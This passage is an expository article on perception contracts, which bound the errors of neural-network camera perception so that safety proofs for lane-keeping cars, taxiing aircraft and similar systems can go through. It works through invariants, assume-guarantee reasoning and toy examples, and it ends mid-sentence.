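# Perception contracts: replacing "correct perception" with error bounds in safety proofs

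## Background: a vehicle steered by a camera and a neural network

A perception contract is a mathematical bound on the errors of a vehicle's camera-based perception. As long as the errors stay within the bound, the vehicle as a whole provably stays safe. The idea comes from formal verification, a branch of computer science that tries to prove that a system meets a requirement in every case its model allows, whereas testing can only sample cases. *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea under that name and tried it on a small electric car and a farm robot. The vehicles concerned all steer by what a neural network extracts from camera images. Ordinary products such as lane-keeping assistants and adaptive cruise control already have this basic design, as the survey *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous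 Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) notes.

### The loop from image to steering and back

*Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions* (Hsieh, Li and colleagues, 2022) models a lane-keeping car as four functions that take one another's outputs as inputs. Time runs in short steps. At step t, the car's state x(t) consists of the position of the middle of the front axle and the direction the car points.

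The sensor s turns this state into an image. The image also depends on conditions such as lighting, weather, road surface and the type of lane marking, so the same car on the same spot produces different images at dawn and at noon. The symbol e stands for all these conditions, and the camera image at step t is s(x(t), e).

The perception module h uses the image to estimate the car's distance from the lane centre and the angle between the car's direction and the lane's. In this car, a neural network called LaneNet picks out the pixels that belong to lane markings, and conventional code then fits curves through those pixels and converts them to a bird's-eye view. LaneNet takes colour images of 512 by 256 pixels, so h reduces 393,216 numbers to two.

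The controller g turns those two numbers into a steering angle. Last come the dynamics f, a short set of textbook equations that give the car's next state from its present state and the steering angle. Put together, the four functions make a single equation:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), g(h(s(x(t), e))))

The camera takes a picture from the car's current position. The perception module extracts an estimate from the picture, and the controller uses it to set a steering angle. The car then moves, and the camera takes its next picture from the new position. Engineers call this cycle a closed loop.

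Because the car steers in a loop, the harm from an error depends on what happens next. If a single estimate places the car 30 centimetres to the left of its true position, the controller steers slightly right and can steer back after the next image. If every estimate is off by 30 centimetres in the same direction, the car settles into the wrong place in the lane. Hsieh and colleagues therefore expect an analysis of the whole loop to tolerate occasional mistakes, whereas an analysis of the network alone has to count each one.

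Engineers understand some of the four functions much better than others. The controller is a short program, and the dynamics are standard mechanics. The perception module is also a program, but with perhaps millions of learned parameters. Nobody has a formula for the sensor, s, because it would have to describe how every road looks in every light. Hsieh and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to prove anything mathematical about s.

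Papers also differ in how they treat e. Hsieh's group holds e fixed for a whole drive, but concedes that real conditions change and that no one can list them all. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) draw a new e at every step from an unknown probability distribution. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) merge the sensor and network into one function h(x, e). This doesn't affect the analysis of the controller, because the controller receives only the resulting estimate.

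### Ground truth and estimate

Ground truth is the true value of the quantity the perception module estimates. For the lane-keeping car, it is the actual distance from the lane centre and the actual angle to the lane. Hsieh and colleagues write it as m\*(x). The car's state and the geometry of the lane completely determine the ground truth, so it does not depend on e, but the estimate h(s(x, e)) does. Suppose a car is 50 centimetres left of centre. The module might estimate 47 centimetres at noon and 38 at dawn. The ground truth is 50 both times, so the perception error is 3 centimetres at noon and 12 at dawn.

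Measuring that error requires both numbers for the same image. This takes no effort in a simulator, because the program that draws the scene also placed the car in it. A real vehicle needs extra equipment. Hsieh and colleagues mention accurate additional sensors such as GPS, and Astorga and colleagues have in mind special environments with enough position sensors to observe the true values. Mitra and colleagues judge such instrumented, controlled experiments more expensive than simulation but reasonably accessible.

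In ordinary use the car has no such second measurement. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, point out that a system uses a network for perception because it lacks the true state. Fitting every car with test-track positioning and an exact map of every lane would leave the camera little to do and remove much of the appeal of a cheap camera with a pretrained network. Developers can therefore measure perception errors beforehand, on roads and in weather they choose, but the car cannot measure them while it drives.

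### Safety properties, reachable sets and invariants

A safety property is a requirement that something never happen, which for the lane-keeping car is leaving the lane. On a straight lane of width W, with y the sideways distance of the front axle's midpoint from the centre line, the unsafe states are those with |y| > W/2. (This definition is lenient, since half the axle is over the line by then. Subtracting half the car's width from W/2 would give a stricter one.) The car is safe if no drive that begins in a given set of starting states, under any e in a given range, ever enters an unsafe state. The claim holds only for those starting states and that range of e, so a proof for dry roads in daylight does not establish safety at night.

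Developers look for violations by running a simulator many times. Mitra and colleagues doubt that simulation alone gives enough confidence for a safety-critical vehicle, because a violation could still occur in a run that nobody tried. A proof has to cover those runs too, and there are two common ways to get one.

A toy car shows both. It has no heading, only a distance d from the lane centre in metres, and at each step its controller shifts it sideways by half the estimated distance z:

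d(t+1) = d(t) − z(t)/2

We assume for now that perception is perfect, so z = d and the distance halves at every step. If the car starts within 1 metre of the centre, it is within 50 centimetres after one step and within 25 after two. The reachable set, meaning all the states the car can reach from its starting states, is the interval from −1 to 1. In a lane 4 metres wide, states more than 2 metres from the centre are unsafe. The reachable set contains none of them, so the toy car is safe. For realistic vehicle models, the exact reachable set is usually too hard to compute, so tools compute a larger set that contains it. If the larger set contains no unsafe states, neither does the exact one.

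The other way does not need the reachable set. Astorga and colleagues define an invariant as a condition that holds in every reachable state. If no unsafe state meets the condition, the system is safe. Checking that a condition is an invariant would seem to require the reachable set, so in practice people look for an inductive invariant, which has to pass two easier tests. Every starting state must meet the condition, and a single step from any state that meets it must lead to another state that meets it. By mathematical induction, the condition then holds throughout a drive of any length. In the toy example, |d| ≤ 1 passes both tests, because half of a number no larger than 1 is also no larger than 1.

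With a real car, the obvious condition often fails the second test. For example, a car at the very edge of its lane, pointing outwards, meets the condition "the car is inside its lane" now but breaks it one step later. The car may never reach such a state, but the condition alone does not rule it out, so the induction fails. The remedy is to strengthen the condition, for instance by limiting the car's angle more tightly the nearer it is to the edge. Conditions may also compare two successive steps. Astorga and colleagues give the example that a car well away from the centre line must be closer to it at the next step. This becomes a condition on single states once the state includes the car's previous position.

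### Assume-guarantee reasoning

Perfect perception was a convenience, and the toy car can do without it. Let the estimate be off by at most r metres, so that z = d + error with |error| ≤ r. The next distance is then (d − error)/2, which gives

|d(t+1)| ≤ (|d(t)| + r)/2

If |d| ≤ 1 and r ≤ 1, the right-hand side is at most 1, so the old invariant still holds for any mixture of errors up to 1 metre. It can fail with errors of 1.2 metres. A car 1 metre right of centre, with an estimate that puts it 20 centimetres left, moves 10 centimetres further right and ends up 1.1 metres from centre. The proof doesn't refer to images or a network, so it applies to any perception module whose errors stay within the bound.

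The general pattern is assume-guarantee reasoning, which proves the whole system safe by assuming something about one part and then checking separately that this part satisfies the assumption. Păsăreanu and colleagues apply it to an aircraft that taxis by camera and must not run off the taxiway. They split the loop into the controller and dynamics, and the sensor and perception network. Their rule has two premises.

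1. The controller and the dynamics keep the aircraft on the taxiway whenever the estimates they receive satisfy an assumption A.
2. The sensor and the network always produce estimates that satisfy A.

These imply that the complete aircraft stays on the taxiway. For the toy car, A would be "the error is at most 1 metre".

The first premise concerns conventional software and mechanics, for which verification tools have existed for decades. Păsăreanu and colleagues begin by checking it with perfect perception, which reveals faults in the controller that a better network could not fix. The second premise is harder, and they consider a formal check of it infeasible because the network is too complex and because nobody can accurately model the camera and the random conditions around it. Astorga and colleagues agree and instead rely on extensive testing with field and synthetic images. Peper and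 colleagues add that an assumption that held where the developers tested it can fail when the vehicle moves to a new environment.

### What a neural network verifier proves

There are, however, tools that prove things about neural networks, and it is natural to ask whether they could help with the second premise. A neural network verifier takes a trained network N, a set of inputs V and a condition Q on the output. It then tries to settle the statement

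for every input v in V, the output N(v) satisfies Q.

The tool either finds a counterexample, which is an input in V whose output breaks Q, or proves that none exists (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025, *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*). In practice it may also run out of time.

Such a statement works well for ACAS Xu, the oldest benchmark in the field. Its networks advise an aircraft on how to avoid another aircraft, the intruder. They take five inputs, including the distance to the intruder and the relative angles and speeds, and choose one of five advisories. One property the designers specified is that the network does not advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Here V is a range for each of the five inputs, and Q excludes that one advisory. When researchers first posed these problems, verification took from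 seconds to days, and some runs never finished. This year, the organisers of the annual competition for verification tools allowed 116 seconds per property (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

For networks that classify images, the usual property is local robustness: small changes to the pixels of a given image do not change the answer. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) has the standard definition. Fix an image v and a set of allowed changes to it, commonly all those that alter no pixel value by more than some small ε. The network is locally robust at v if it assigns every image in that set to the same class as v. For networks that output a number, such as a distance, Cordeiro and colleagues give the matching version, in which the output may move by at most a small δ:

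if ‖v′ − v‖ ≤ ε, then ‖N(v′) − N(v)‖ ≤ δ

Such a proof covers far more inputs than any test could. One benchmark in the 2026 competition uses thumbnail images of 3,072 colour values each and lets every value shift up or down by at most one brightness level out of 255. Each thumbnail therefore has up to 3^3072 variants, a number with more than 1,400 digits, and a verifier can check all of them in one query with a limit of 100 seconds.

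The tools can now handle much larger networks than before. Ladner and colleagues list an image classifier with 138 million parameters among the benchmarks, and the winning tool settled 3,164 problems in the main track, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample. Some problems remain hard even on much smaller networks. On six image classifiers trained specifically to be provably robust, the same tool failed to finish about 5% of 60,000 robustness queries within 1,000 seconds each.

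Local robustness requires the network to give similar outputs on near-identical images, but those outputs could all be wrong. For ACAS Xu, the engineers could also state what a correct output is, because each of the five inputs is a named physical quantity. The lane-keeping network receives 393,216 colour values, none of which is by itself a distance or an angle, so it is less clear what condition its output should satisfy.

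## Why correct perception resists formal specification

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that whenever the road in the camera image bends strongly to the right, the network never suggests steering strongly to the left. The example comes from Cheng, Huang and colleagues in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*. Any driver understands it, yet no verifier can work with it as it stands. The argument for this has three premises:

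1. Verifying a network requires a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs.
2. Nobody can define "images in which the road bends right" as a condition on pixel values.
3. Without a defined set of inputs, there is nothing to verify.

If all three hold, "the network perceives correctly" is not a property that anyone can prove. They do not hold equally well.

### How far the premises hold

The first premise is true by definition. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) defines a specification as such a pair, the V and Q of the previous section. In the driving example, Q is easy to define because the network outputs a few numbers and "strongly left" can mean anything beyond a chosen angle, but V is hard to define.

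A specification of correct perception has to restrict the inputs it covers. Cheng and colleagues report that if V contains every possible image, the verifier always finds a counterexample, such as a picture without any texture, which experts dismiss because no camera on a road would take it. Another possible specification requires any two images that differ by at most ε to receive the same class. Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019), in *CAMUS*, call this global robustness and consider it intractable to verify. It would also be useless over all possible images, because a picture of a left bend can be turned into a picture of a right bend through a series of changes, each no larger than ε, so only a network that puts every image in the same class would satisfy it.

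The images that show a right bend could be defined, but nobody has a definition short enough to write down. An image is a finite array of numbers, so in principle a panel of drivers could go through every possible array and list the ones that show a right bend, and that list would be a definition. But with 256 levels per colour value, the lane-keeping network's input allows 256^393,216 arrays, a number with about 947,000 digits.

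For ordinary software, the specification is often much simpler than the program. A sorting program may be intricate, but its specification only requires the output to be in order and contain the same items as the input. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) notes that termination and freedom from deadlock are natural requirements for programs, but that it may be unclear what correctness means for networks. A specification that defined a right bend in the road in terms of pixels would have to recognise right bends, which is the task the network is meant to perform. Geng, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, conclude that writing such a specification by hand is no easier than programming a solution to the whole task.

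Correct perception is hard to specify even when the quantity being perceived is exact, such as the distance from the lane centre. There is no formula that picks out the images taken 50 centimetres left of centre. Vague words add to the difficulty. Hu, Salay and colleagues point out in *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance* that people do not agree on what a pedestrian is. Someone on a scooter, for example, is a doubtful case.

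An image may not determine the correct output. A narrow road seen from a low camera can look exactly like a wide road seen from a high one, but the distance to the centre line differs between the two, so no single output is correct for that image. Correctness therefore depends on how the output relates to the state of the world, and a condition on pixels alone cannot capture it.

The last premise is too strong. Without a defined V, a verifier cannot check the property about right bends, but it can check other properties whose input sets people can define. It can also check the original property if someone describes the input set in terms other than pixels, and researchers have tried both approaches.

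### Neighbourhoods of labelled images

The input set for local robustness is a small neighbourhood of one image that a person has labelled. The label specifies the correct output, so the class doesn't need a definition. The property does not cover images outside the neighbourhood, and someone has to decide how large the neighbourhood should be.

Hu and colleagues propose using human performance to decide how large an image change a network must handle. If a change does not affect what people see in an image, the network must handle it too. Each of their requirements specifies a transformation defined by a formula (such as adding noise or rotating the image), a range for its parameters, and how each output should respond. When noise is added, all of a detector's outputs should stay the same. If an object shifts sideways, its reported position should shift with it while its class stays the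 same.

To find the range, they increase the strength of the change until a measure of image quality, based on research into human vision, indicates that people would notice. For one street photograph, random noise stayed invisible up to a variance of 0.067. They then added noise with a variance of only 0.001 and ran YOLOv4, a widely used object detector. It now mistook a sign for a traffic light and found a car it had missed in the clean picture. Both changes break the requirement, although finding the car is an improvement. A detector that missed the car in both pictures would meet the requirement for that car.

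Hu and colleagues doubt that a full specification is feasible. Their method needs a formula for each change, and they have none for different clothing on a pedestrian. The requirement is also only as good as the quality measure that sets its range, which is used in place of human observers.

Geng and colleagues have a more basic objection to all specifications of this type, which they call "data as specification". They worked with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and measured the distance between two images as the largest difference in any one pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. One test image of a 1 is 0.53 from the nearest training image, but the network classifies an altered version of that training image, only 0.2 away from it, as an 8. Any neighbourhood that a verifier can certify around the training image must therefore have a radius below 0.2, which leaves the test image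 far outside. Two images of the same digit were always much more than 0.05 apart, and 0.05 was the largest radius in the 2021 verification competition. By their count, certifying the neighbourhoods of all the training images would cover 0% of the test images.

Part of this gap comes from how distance between images is measured. If a pen stroke shifts by one pixel, some pixels change from black to white and the distance jumps to nearly 1, although the digit looks the same. This objection is strongest against neighbourhoods defined pixel by pixel, which are also the ones verifiers handle best.

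### Specifications taken from inside the network

Geng and colleagues try to define a better input set using the states of the network's neurons. In the networks they studied, each neuron is either on or off for a given image. They passed all the training images of a digit through the network and noted which neurons were on for at least 99% of them, and which were off for at least 99%. These neurons and their states form the digit's activation pattern, and the remaining neurons can be on or off. The input set consists of all images that produce the pattern, however different their pixels are.

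A verifier proved that the network classifies every image that follows the pattern for the digit 1 as a 1. Of the 1,135 ones in the test set, 959 (84%) follow this pattern, and for the other digits the share ranges from 71% to 82%. The proof depends on the 99% threshold used to make the pattern. A looser pattern, made only of neurons that behave the same way for every training image of a 1, covers 99% of the test images of that digit, but the verifier found images that follow it and are misclassified. On small colour photographs, patterns made at a 90% threshold allowed proofs for three of seven images at ten times the usual radius, but each proof ruled out only one wrong class.

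These patterns describe what the network treats as a typical 1, which may not actually be a 1. Across the ten digits, 24 test images follow the 99% pattern of a digit other than their label, and for those images the proof guarantees the wrong answer. Geng and colleagues attribute some of these cases to doubtful labels. The patterns are also harder to verify in large networks. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) describes ways to find the smallest pattern that suffices, but for large networks it offers statistical estimates because formal verification was still impractical.

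Cheng and colleagues also use inner neurons, but they rely on human labels to specify what an image shows. Their method applies to direct-perception networks, which convert an image directly into something a controller can use, such as the next point to drive to. People first label a set of images according to whether the road bends right. A small additional network, the input characteriser, then learns to reproduce these labels from the values of neurons in one of the main network's last layers. The verifier can then check whether any combination of values in that layer makes the characteriser report a right bend while the main network steers left. It doesn't need to analyse the earlier layers, which also makes the problem much smaller.

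If the layer may take any values, the answer is usually yes, for combinations that no real image produces. Cheng and colleagues therefore restricted each neuron to the range it showed on the training images, say from −0.1 to 0.6. These ranges proved too loose, so in some cases they also limited the difference between neighbouring neurons. The proof then depends on every future image keeping the neurons within these limits, and a monitor in the car has to raise a warning when one does not.

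In "Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks", Cheng et al. specify a property of an image, such as a road that bends right, by training a classifier to detect it from the network's late layers. They tested this on a network developed by Audi, with images from a stretch of the German A9 motorway. They proved that the network never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends right, but could not prove that it never suggests going straight on in such cases, and they suspect that the network itself is at fault. For some properties they could not train a useful classifier. One meant to detect vehicles in the neighbouring lanes did little better than chance, which they think is because the last layers keep only what the network needs for its output.

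The proof requires the characteriser to be right about every possible image, a condition Cheng and colleagues call perfect generalisation. They concede that this condition may not hold, and replace the guarantee with one that holds with probability 1 − γ, where γ is the chance that an image shows a right bend and the characteriser misses it. γ can be much smaller than the share of right bends that the proof leaves out. If 10% of images show a right bend and the characteriser misses 2% of those, γ is only 0.2%. The missed images may well be the dangerous ones, because the characteriser reads the same neurons as the output layers. If the earlier layers encode a right bend as a left one, both are likely to be wrong.

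### Describing the scene instead of the image

Yang and Rinard (2019), in *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, approach the input set from the side of the world. Their specification has a state space, which contains the situations of interest, and an observation process, which gives the images a camera can take in each of them. The inputs that matter are all the images that the observation process produces from some state. The state also supplies the correct answer, so nobody has to define it over pixels. When several states produce the same image x, all their true values y count, and the network's error is its distance from the farthest:

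e(x) = max |N(x) − y|

The test case is a drawn road with a centre line and two side lines under a black sky. A camera one metre above the road can move up to 2 metres to either side of the centre line and turn up to 60 degrees either way. It takes greyscale images of 32 by 32 pixels, from which a small network estimates the camera's offset and angle. A few matrix multiplications determine where the line of sight through each pixel meets the road, which determines the pixel's brightness.

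Yang and Rinard's algorithm, Tiler, cuts the state space into small rectangles. In one rectangle, for example, the offset might run from 10.0 to 10.1 units, where a unit is about 5 centimetres. For each pixel, Tiler computes the darkest and brightest values that can occur while the camera moves within the rectangle. These ranges define a box of images that contains every image from the rectangle, along with many that no camera position produces. A verifier then bounds the network's output over the whole box. If the bounds are 9.2 and 11.0, the error is at most 1.0, the larger of 11.0 − 10.0 and 10.1 − 9.2. The largest such error bound over all rectangles holds for the entire state space.

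The computation solved four optimisation problems for each of 960,000 rectangles, which took about 15 hours on 40 processors. It proved that the offset estimate is never wrong by more than 12.66 units, or about 63 centimetres, and the angle estimate never by more than 7.13 degrees. Over 99% of the state space, the offset error stays below 2.65 units, or about 13 centimetres. Sampling found an actual offset error of 9.12 units, so the 12.66-unit bound is not very loose. The toy car from the previous section tolerates errors up to 1 metre, so a proved bound of 63 centimetres would complete its safety proof without any statistics.

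But the bound holds only for the drawn road. The observation process doesn't produce photographs with shadows or wet patches on the asphalt, so the result doesn't cover them. Adding more conditions quickly lengthens the computation. If the camera's height could also take 100 values, there would be 96 million boxes, and at the same speed the computation would run for two months. Yang and Rinard expect the method to suit problems with few state variables and an observation process that one can model precisely.

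CAMUS has the same structure with a driving simulator as the observation process. The simulator g turns a configuration s, which lists such things as the number of pedestrians and their positions, into an image. The perception module p has to recover the configuration from the image:

‖s − p(g(s))‖ ≤ ε for every configuration s

Defining a pedestrian as whatever the simulator draws as one gets around the missing definition, but the property can still require more than any network can do. If a pedestrian is hidden behind a van, the image is the same wherever the person stands behind it, so no network can recover the position. Girard-Satabin and colleagues allow parameters that do not matter to be left out, but a hidden pedestrian may matter a great deal.

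The idea applies to far more than a road with three lines, but the paper's own example is much narrower. It uses black-and-white images in which single white pixels represent obstacles, and the network must raise an alert if one lies in the lower half. This input set is easy to define over pixels, so the example avoids the difficulty that motivates the method. The paper leaves translating a realistic simulator into logical formulas to future work.

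### Geometric models of the image

A verifier needs something simpler than a simulator, which is a large program. One candidate is a geometric description of how an image changes when the camera or objects move. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, explain why the usual pixel-based neighbourhoods do not help with such changes. A slight turn of the camera can change every pixel, so a neighbourhood large enough to include the new image would also include almost any other image.

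One method cuts a scene into separate objects and moves each by a simple rule that depends on the state. In Acrobot, for example, a standard control task with two linked arms, the picture of the upper arm rotates by that arm's angle. The picture of the lower arm rotates by its own angle and shifts to wherever the upper arm ends. If the angles are known only to within a few degrees, each pixel can take a range of values. The method computes limits on each pixel's value, then overlays the objects to get limits for the whole image.

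A verifier propagates these limits through the controller and the equations of motion to get a set containing every possible next state. Repeating this gives the reachable set several steps ahead. Estornell and colleagues did this for three simulated tasks with colour images of 100 by 100 pixels. Computing the limits on the image took 4 to 26 seconds, depending on the task. The sets grow looser with each step, most of all for Acrobot's lower arm.

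Some controllers turn images directly into actions without outputting a state estimate, so there is no estimate to judge as correct or incorrect. The safety requirement concerns only which states the system can reach. This removes the need to define correct perception, but the proof still has to account for which image the controller receives in each state.

Real scenes rarely consist of cut-out shapes, but for flat objects an exact formula gives how the image changes when the camera moves or turns. In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) apply it to photographs of traffic signs, road markings and runways. They start from a real photograph with a known label and verify that the network's answer stays the same under, for example, a turn of up to 10 degrees. This is in effect local robustness with a neighbourhood defined by camera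 movement. The formula assumes that the object is flat, that the lens distortion is known, and that nothing blocks the view as the camera moves.

*Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) deals with scenes that have depth, using models learned from photographs. Each model represents a scene as soft, coloured blobs in space, and the method can handle more than 750,000 of them. For a whole range of camera positions and directions, it computes a darkest and a brightest value for each pixel, and every image rendered from that range lies between these limits. Such scenes are much more complex than Yang and Rinard's painted lines. However, the limits apply to images of the blobs and don't show that the blobs match the real scene. Peper and colleagues call the soundness of such learned scenes an open question.

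### The assumption moves to the camera

Yang and Rinard's painted road and Estornell's cut-out arms solve the specification problem in the same way. Both replace "all images in which the road bends right" with "all images that the model produces from states in which the road bends right". The road's shape is part of the state and easy to define. This method replaces the part of the input specification that nobody could write down with an assumption about the camera and the scene, which Hsieh and colleagues considered impossible to prove mathematically.

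Let G(s) be the set of images that the real camera can take in state s, and M(s) the set that the model produces. The assumption must guarantee that G(s) lies inside M(s) for every state the proof covers. Whatever the verifier proved for all the model's images then also holds for the camera's. The proof does not apply to any real image outside M(s), though the network may still handle that image correctly.

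Those who build such models can reply that this is still progress. An engineer can read Durand's assumptions and judge whether a particular sign is flat and unobstructed, which isn't possible with an unwritten definition of "road bends right". Anyone can also test the model's predictions by taking a picture from a known camera position and comparing it with the model's output. A bad mismatch shows where the model needs repair.

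This reply is weaker when the model is itself a neural network, such as the image generators that researchers have trained for taxiing aircraft. These generators usually vary their images using random numbers that have no physical meaning, so a proof over a range of these numbers does not correspond to any particular range of weather or light. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) removes the random numbers, so that each state yields exactly one image. This simplifies the analysis but leaves out changes in light and weather. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) keeps the variation but ties it to physical quantities such as lighting, each with a stated range, so readers can see which conditions the proof is meant to cover.

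They tested their model on a car that must brake before a stationary obstacle. They divided the possible starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and proved the car safe in 4,677 of them. In each of another 3,498, they found a run that violated the requirement, and the rest were undecided. They also checked the model against images it had not seen in training. Its colour images scored 0.823 for structural similarity, where identical images score 1, compared with 0.489 for an earlier generator with about 130 times as many parameters.

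The improvement is large, but an average similarity of 0.823 does not show that the real images lie inside the model's set. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that "no formal guarantee relates the surrogate to the camera it replaces". Their comparison images also came from a simulator, so they have not tested the model against a real camera yet.

Matching every pixel may be more than safety requires. Real photographs always contain details that the model lacks, such as sensor noise or a stray leaf, but most of these differences do not affect the steering or the brakes. Akinwande and colleagues also made a more relevant comparison, between the distances the perception network estimated from the original images and from the generated ones. When a controller acts on such an estimate, errors in the image matter only through their effect on the estimate, so a perception contract bounds the error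 in the estimate.

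## What a perception contract is

The car in the background section was 50 centimetres left of the lane centre, and its perception module estimated 47 centimetres at noon and 38 at dawn. Whether either error matters depends on how the controller responds. A perception contract specifies which estimates are acceptable for each true position of the car. At 50 centimetres, it might permit any estimate from 20 to 90, and at the edge of the lane, a different range.

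### The definition

Let R be an invariant, here a set of states that contains every starting state and no unsafe one. Let E be the operating conditions that the safety claim covers. A contract M assigns to each true state x a set M(x) of permitted estimates. Miao and colleagues require it to meet two conditions:

1. **Conformance:** for every state x in R and all conditions e in E, the estimate h(s(x, e)) lies in M(x).
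2. **Correctness:** for every state x in R and every estimate z in M(x), the next state f(x, g(z)) lies in R.

Correctness and conformance are the two premises of the assume-guarantee rule from the background section, with M as the assumption. M(x) depends on the state but not on the light or weather, so M(50 cm) must contain both the noon and dawn estimates.

Earlier papers arrange the same ideas differently. In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021), Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues call M an "abstraction" of the perception system if it meets the first condition, and say it "preserves" the invariant if it meets the second. Astorga and colleagues call M a contract if it satisfies correctness alone, and treat conformance as a separate claim about a particular perception module. The word "contract" comes from software engineering, where, according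 to an article in Nautilus, it means a commitment that a program's output will fall within a specified range for a given input.

### The safety theorem

If a contract meets both conditions, a car that starts in R stays in R for the whole drive. The proof is by induction on the number of steps:

1. The car starts in R, because R contains every starting state.
2. Suppose the car is in R at step t. The camera takes a picture under some conditions in E, and the module turns it into an estimate z. By conformance, z lies in M(x(t)).
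3. The controller steers according to z. By correctness, every estimate in M(x(t)) leads to a next state in R, so x(t+1) is in R.
4. The car is therefore in R at every step. Since R contains no unsafe state, the car never enters one.

The argument does not depend on how errors at different steps are related. They may all point the same way, and an adversary could even choose them, as long as each estimate lies in the permitted set for the car's current state.

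This short version treats the dynamics f as exact, but a real car may skid or meet a gust of wind. The theorem that Astorga and colleagues proved in 2023 allows for this by using an environment model, which can permit several next states after the same steering command. It has four premises:

- The environment model covers the real environment. Each real starting state has a counterpart in the model with the same ground truth, and whatever the real environment does next, the model can do too.
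- R is an inductive invariant of the controller and the model under perfect perception, and it rules out unsafe states.
- M is correct: in every model state that satisfies the invariant, acting on any permitted estimate preserves the invariant.
- The real sensor and perception module produce a permitted estimate in every state that the real vehicle reaches.

The first premise has nothing to do with perception and is easy to overlook. Astorga and colleagues give the example of a model that allows for skidding up to some limit but does not represent how wet the road is. If the road is slippery enough for the car to skid beyond that limit, the theorem does not apply, however good the network is.

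The induction doesn't need the second premise's condition of perfect perception to cover the controller's moves, because correctness already covers them. In practice, the condition ensures that the contract permits the exact value as an estimate. If the controller left R even when it was given the car's true position, the contract would have to forbid that position as an estimate.

The last premise concerns only the states that the vehicle reaches, but nobody knows these in advance, so Miao and colleagues require conformance throughout R. In *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023), Li, Yang and colleagues define contracts using reachable sets. They acknowledge that this may look circular, because finding a contract requires a set that contains the reachable states, and the contract is then used to prove where the system can go. They reply that the first set can be very crude, while the contract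 proves a much stronger requirement.

Another argument removes the circularity completely. Suppose conformance holds on some large set of states, and replace the perception module with M, so that the controller may receive any estimate M permits. If every state this substitute system can reach lies in the large set, then so does every state the real system can reach. The same induction proves this, because at each step the real estimate is one that M permits.

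### How much error a lane allows

The toy car from the background section shows what a contract looks like. Its state x is its offset from the lane centre in metres, with positive values to the right, and the lane extends 2 metres to each side. The letter e already stands for the conditions, so let w be the perception error. The estimate is then x + w, and the controller shifts the car by half of it:

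x′ = x − (x + w)/2 = (x − w)/2

Take R to be the lane itself, |x| ≤ 2. The next state is in the lane if x − w lies between −4 and 4, so the permitted errors are

x − 4 ≤ w ≤ x + 4

and M(x) contains all estimates from 2x − 4 to 2x + 4. In the centre of the lane, the estimate may be wrong by 4 metres in either direction. At the right-hand edge, where x = 2, the permitted estimates run from 0 to 8. An estimate below 0 puts the car in the left half of the lane, so the controller steers right and the car leaves the lane. An estimate above 8 makes the car swerve across the whole lane and out the other side.

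A single error bound has to be small enough for the worst state. At the right-hand edge w must not fall below −2, and at the left-hand edge it must not exceed 2, so the largest bound that works everywhere is |w| ≤ 2. The *Nautilus* article compares such a bound to a speedometer that is never off by more than 5 miles per hour. A driver who keeps the needle 5 miles per hour below the limit never speeds, even without knowing more about the fault.

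A single bound is itself a simple contract, with M(x) running from x − 2 to x + 2, but it excludes much of the error that the lane allows. A network that is wrong by up to 3 metres within half a metre of the centre, and by at most 1 metre elsewhere, breaks the single bound but conforms to the larger contract, so the toy car is safe with it. Mitra and colleagues report that single bounds work in fairly stationary environments but become too restrictive as conditions vary more. A contract can follow the network's pattern of errors, including errors that are larger on one side than on the other.

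Other methods also make an error bound depend on where the vehicle is. In *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (2019), Dean and colleagues prove that a suitable controller can keep a system in a region around its training data, where perception errors stay bounded. Their bound depends on how close the system stays to that data, whereas correctness limits errors according to their effect on the vehicle.

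Conformance has to hold at every state, because a network with a small average error can still be unsafe. Suppose the network is perfect except in the last 5 centimetres before the right-hand edge, where it always estimates that the car is 1 metre left of centre. Its error averaged over the width of the lane is less than 4 centimetres, yet a car that starts in that strip leaves the lane in one step. *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control* (2020) gives a similar example in which perception is faulty only around a single point and the system still becomes unstable.

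These numbers also depend on the environment model. If the model allows the road to shift the car by up to 20 centimetres per step, the controller has to leave that much room, and the condition becomes |x − w| ≤ 3.6. The best single bound falls from 2 metres to 1.6. In this example, every 10 centimetres of possible slip reduces the tolerable perception error by 20 centimetres.

### Why the invariant has to be relaxed

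For a real car, "inside the lane" is too weak an invariant, as the background section showed. One common replacement is to require that the car never move further from where it should be. For the toy car, this means |x′| ≤ |x|. To the right of the centre, the permitted errors are then

−x ≤ w ≤ 3x

At the edge of the lane, the range is still −2 to 6 metres. At 20 centimetres from the centre, it shrinks to −20 to 60 centimetres, and at the centre no error is allowed. No camera meets that standard, so no realistic network has a contract for this requirement.

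A car at the centre of the lane is in no danger, since it has the most room there, but it cannot get any closer to the centre, so the slightest error moves it away. Astorga and colleagues note that even an extremely accurate network may place a car on the wrong side of the centre line when the car is very close to the line. The condition |x′| ≤ |x| requires every interval around the centre, however narrow, to be an invariant. An interval that extends c metres to each side allows a single error bound of c metres, so very narrow intervals allow almost no error.

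The remedy is to stop asking for improvement when the car is already close enough. With a threshold of half a metre, the requirement becomes

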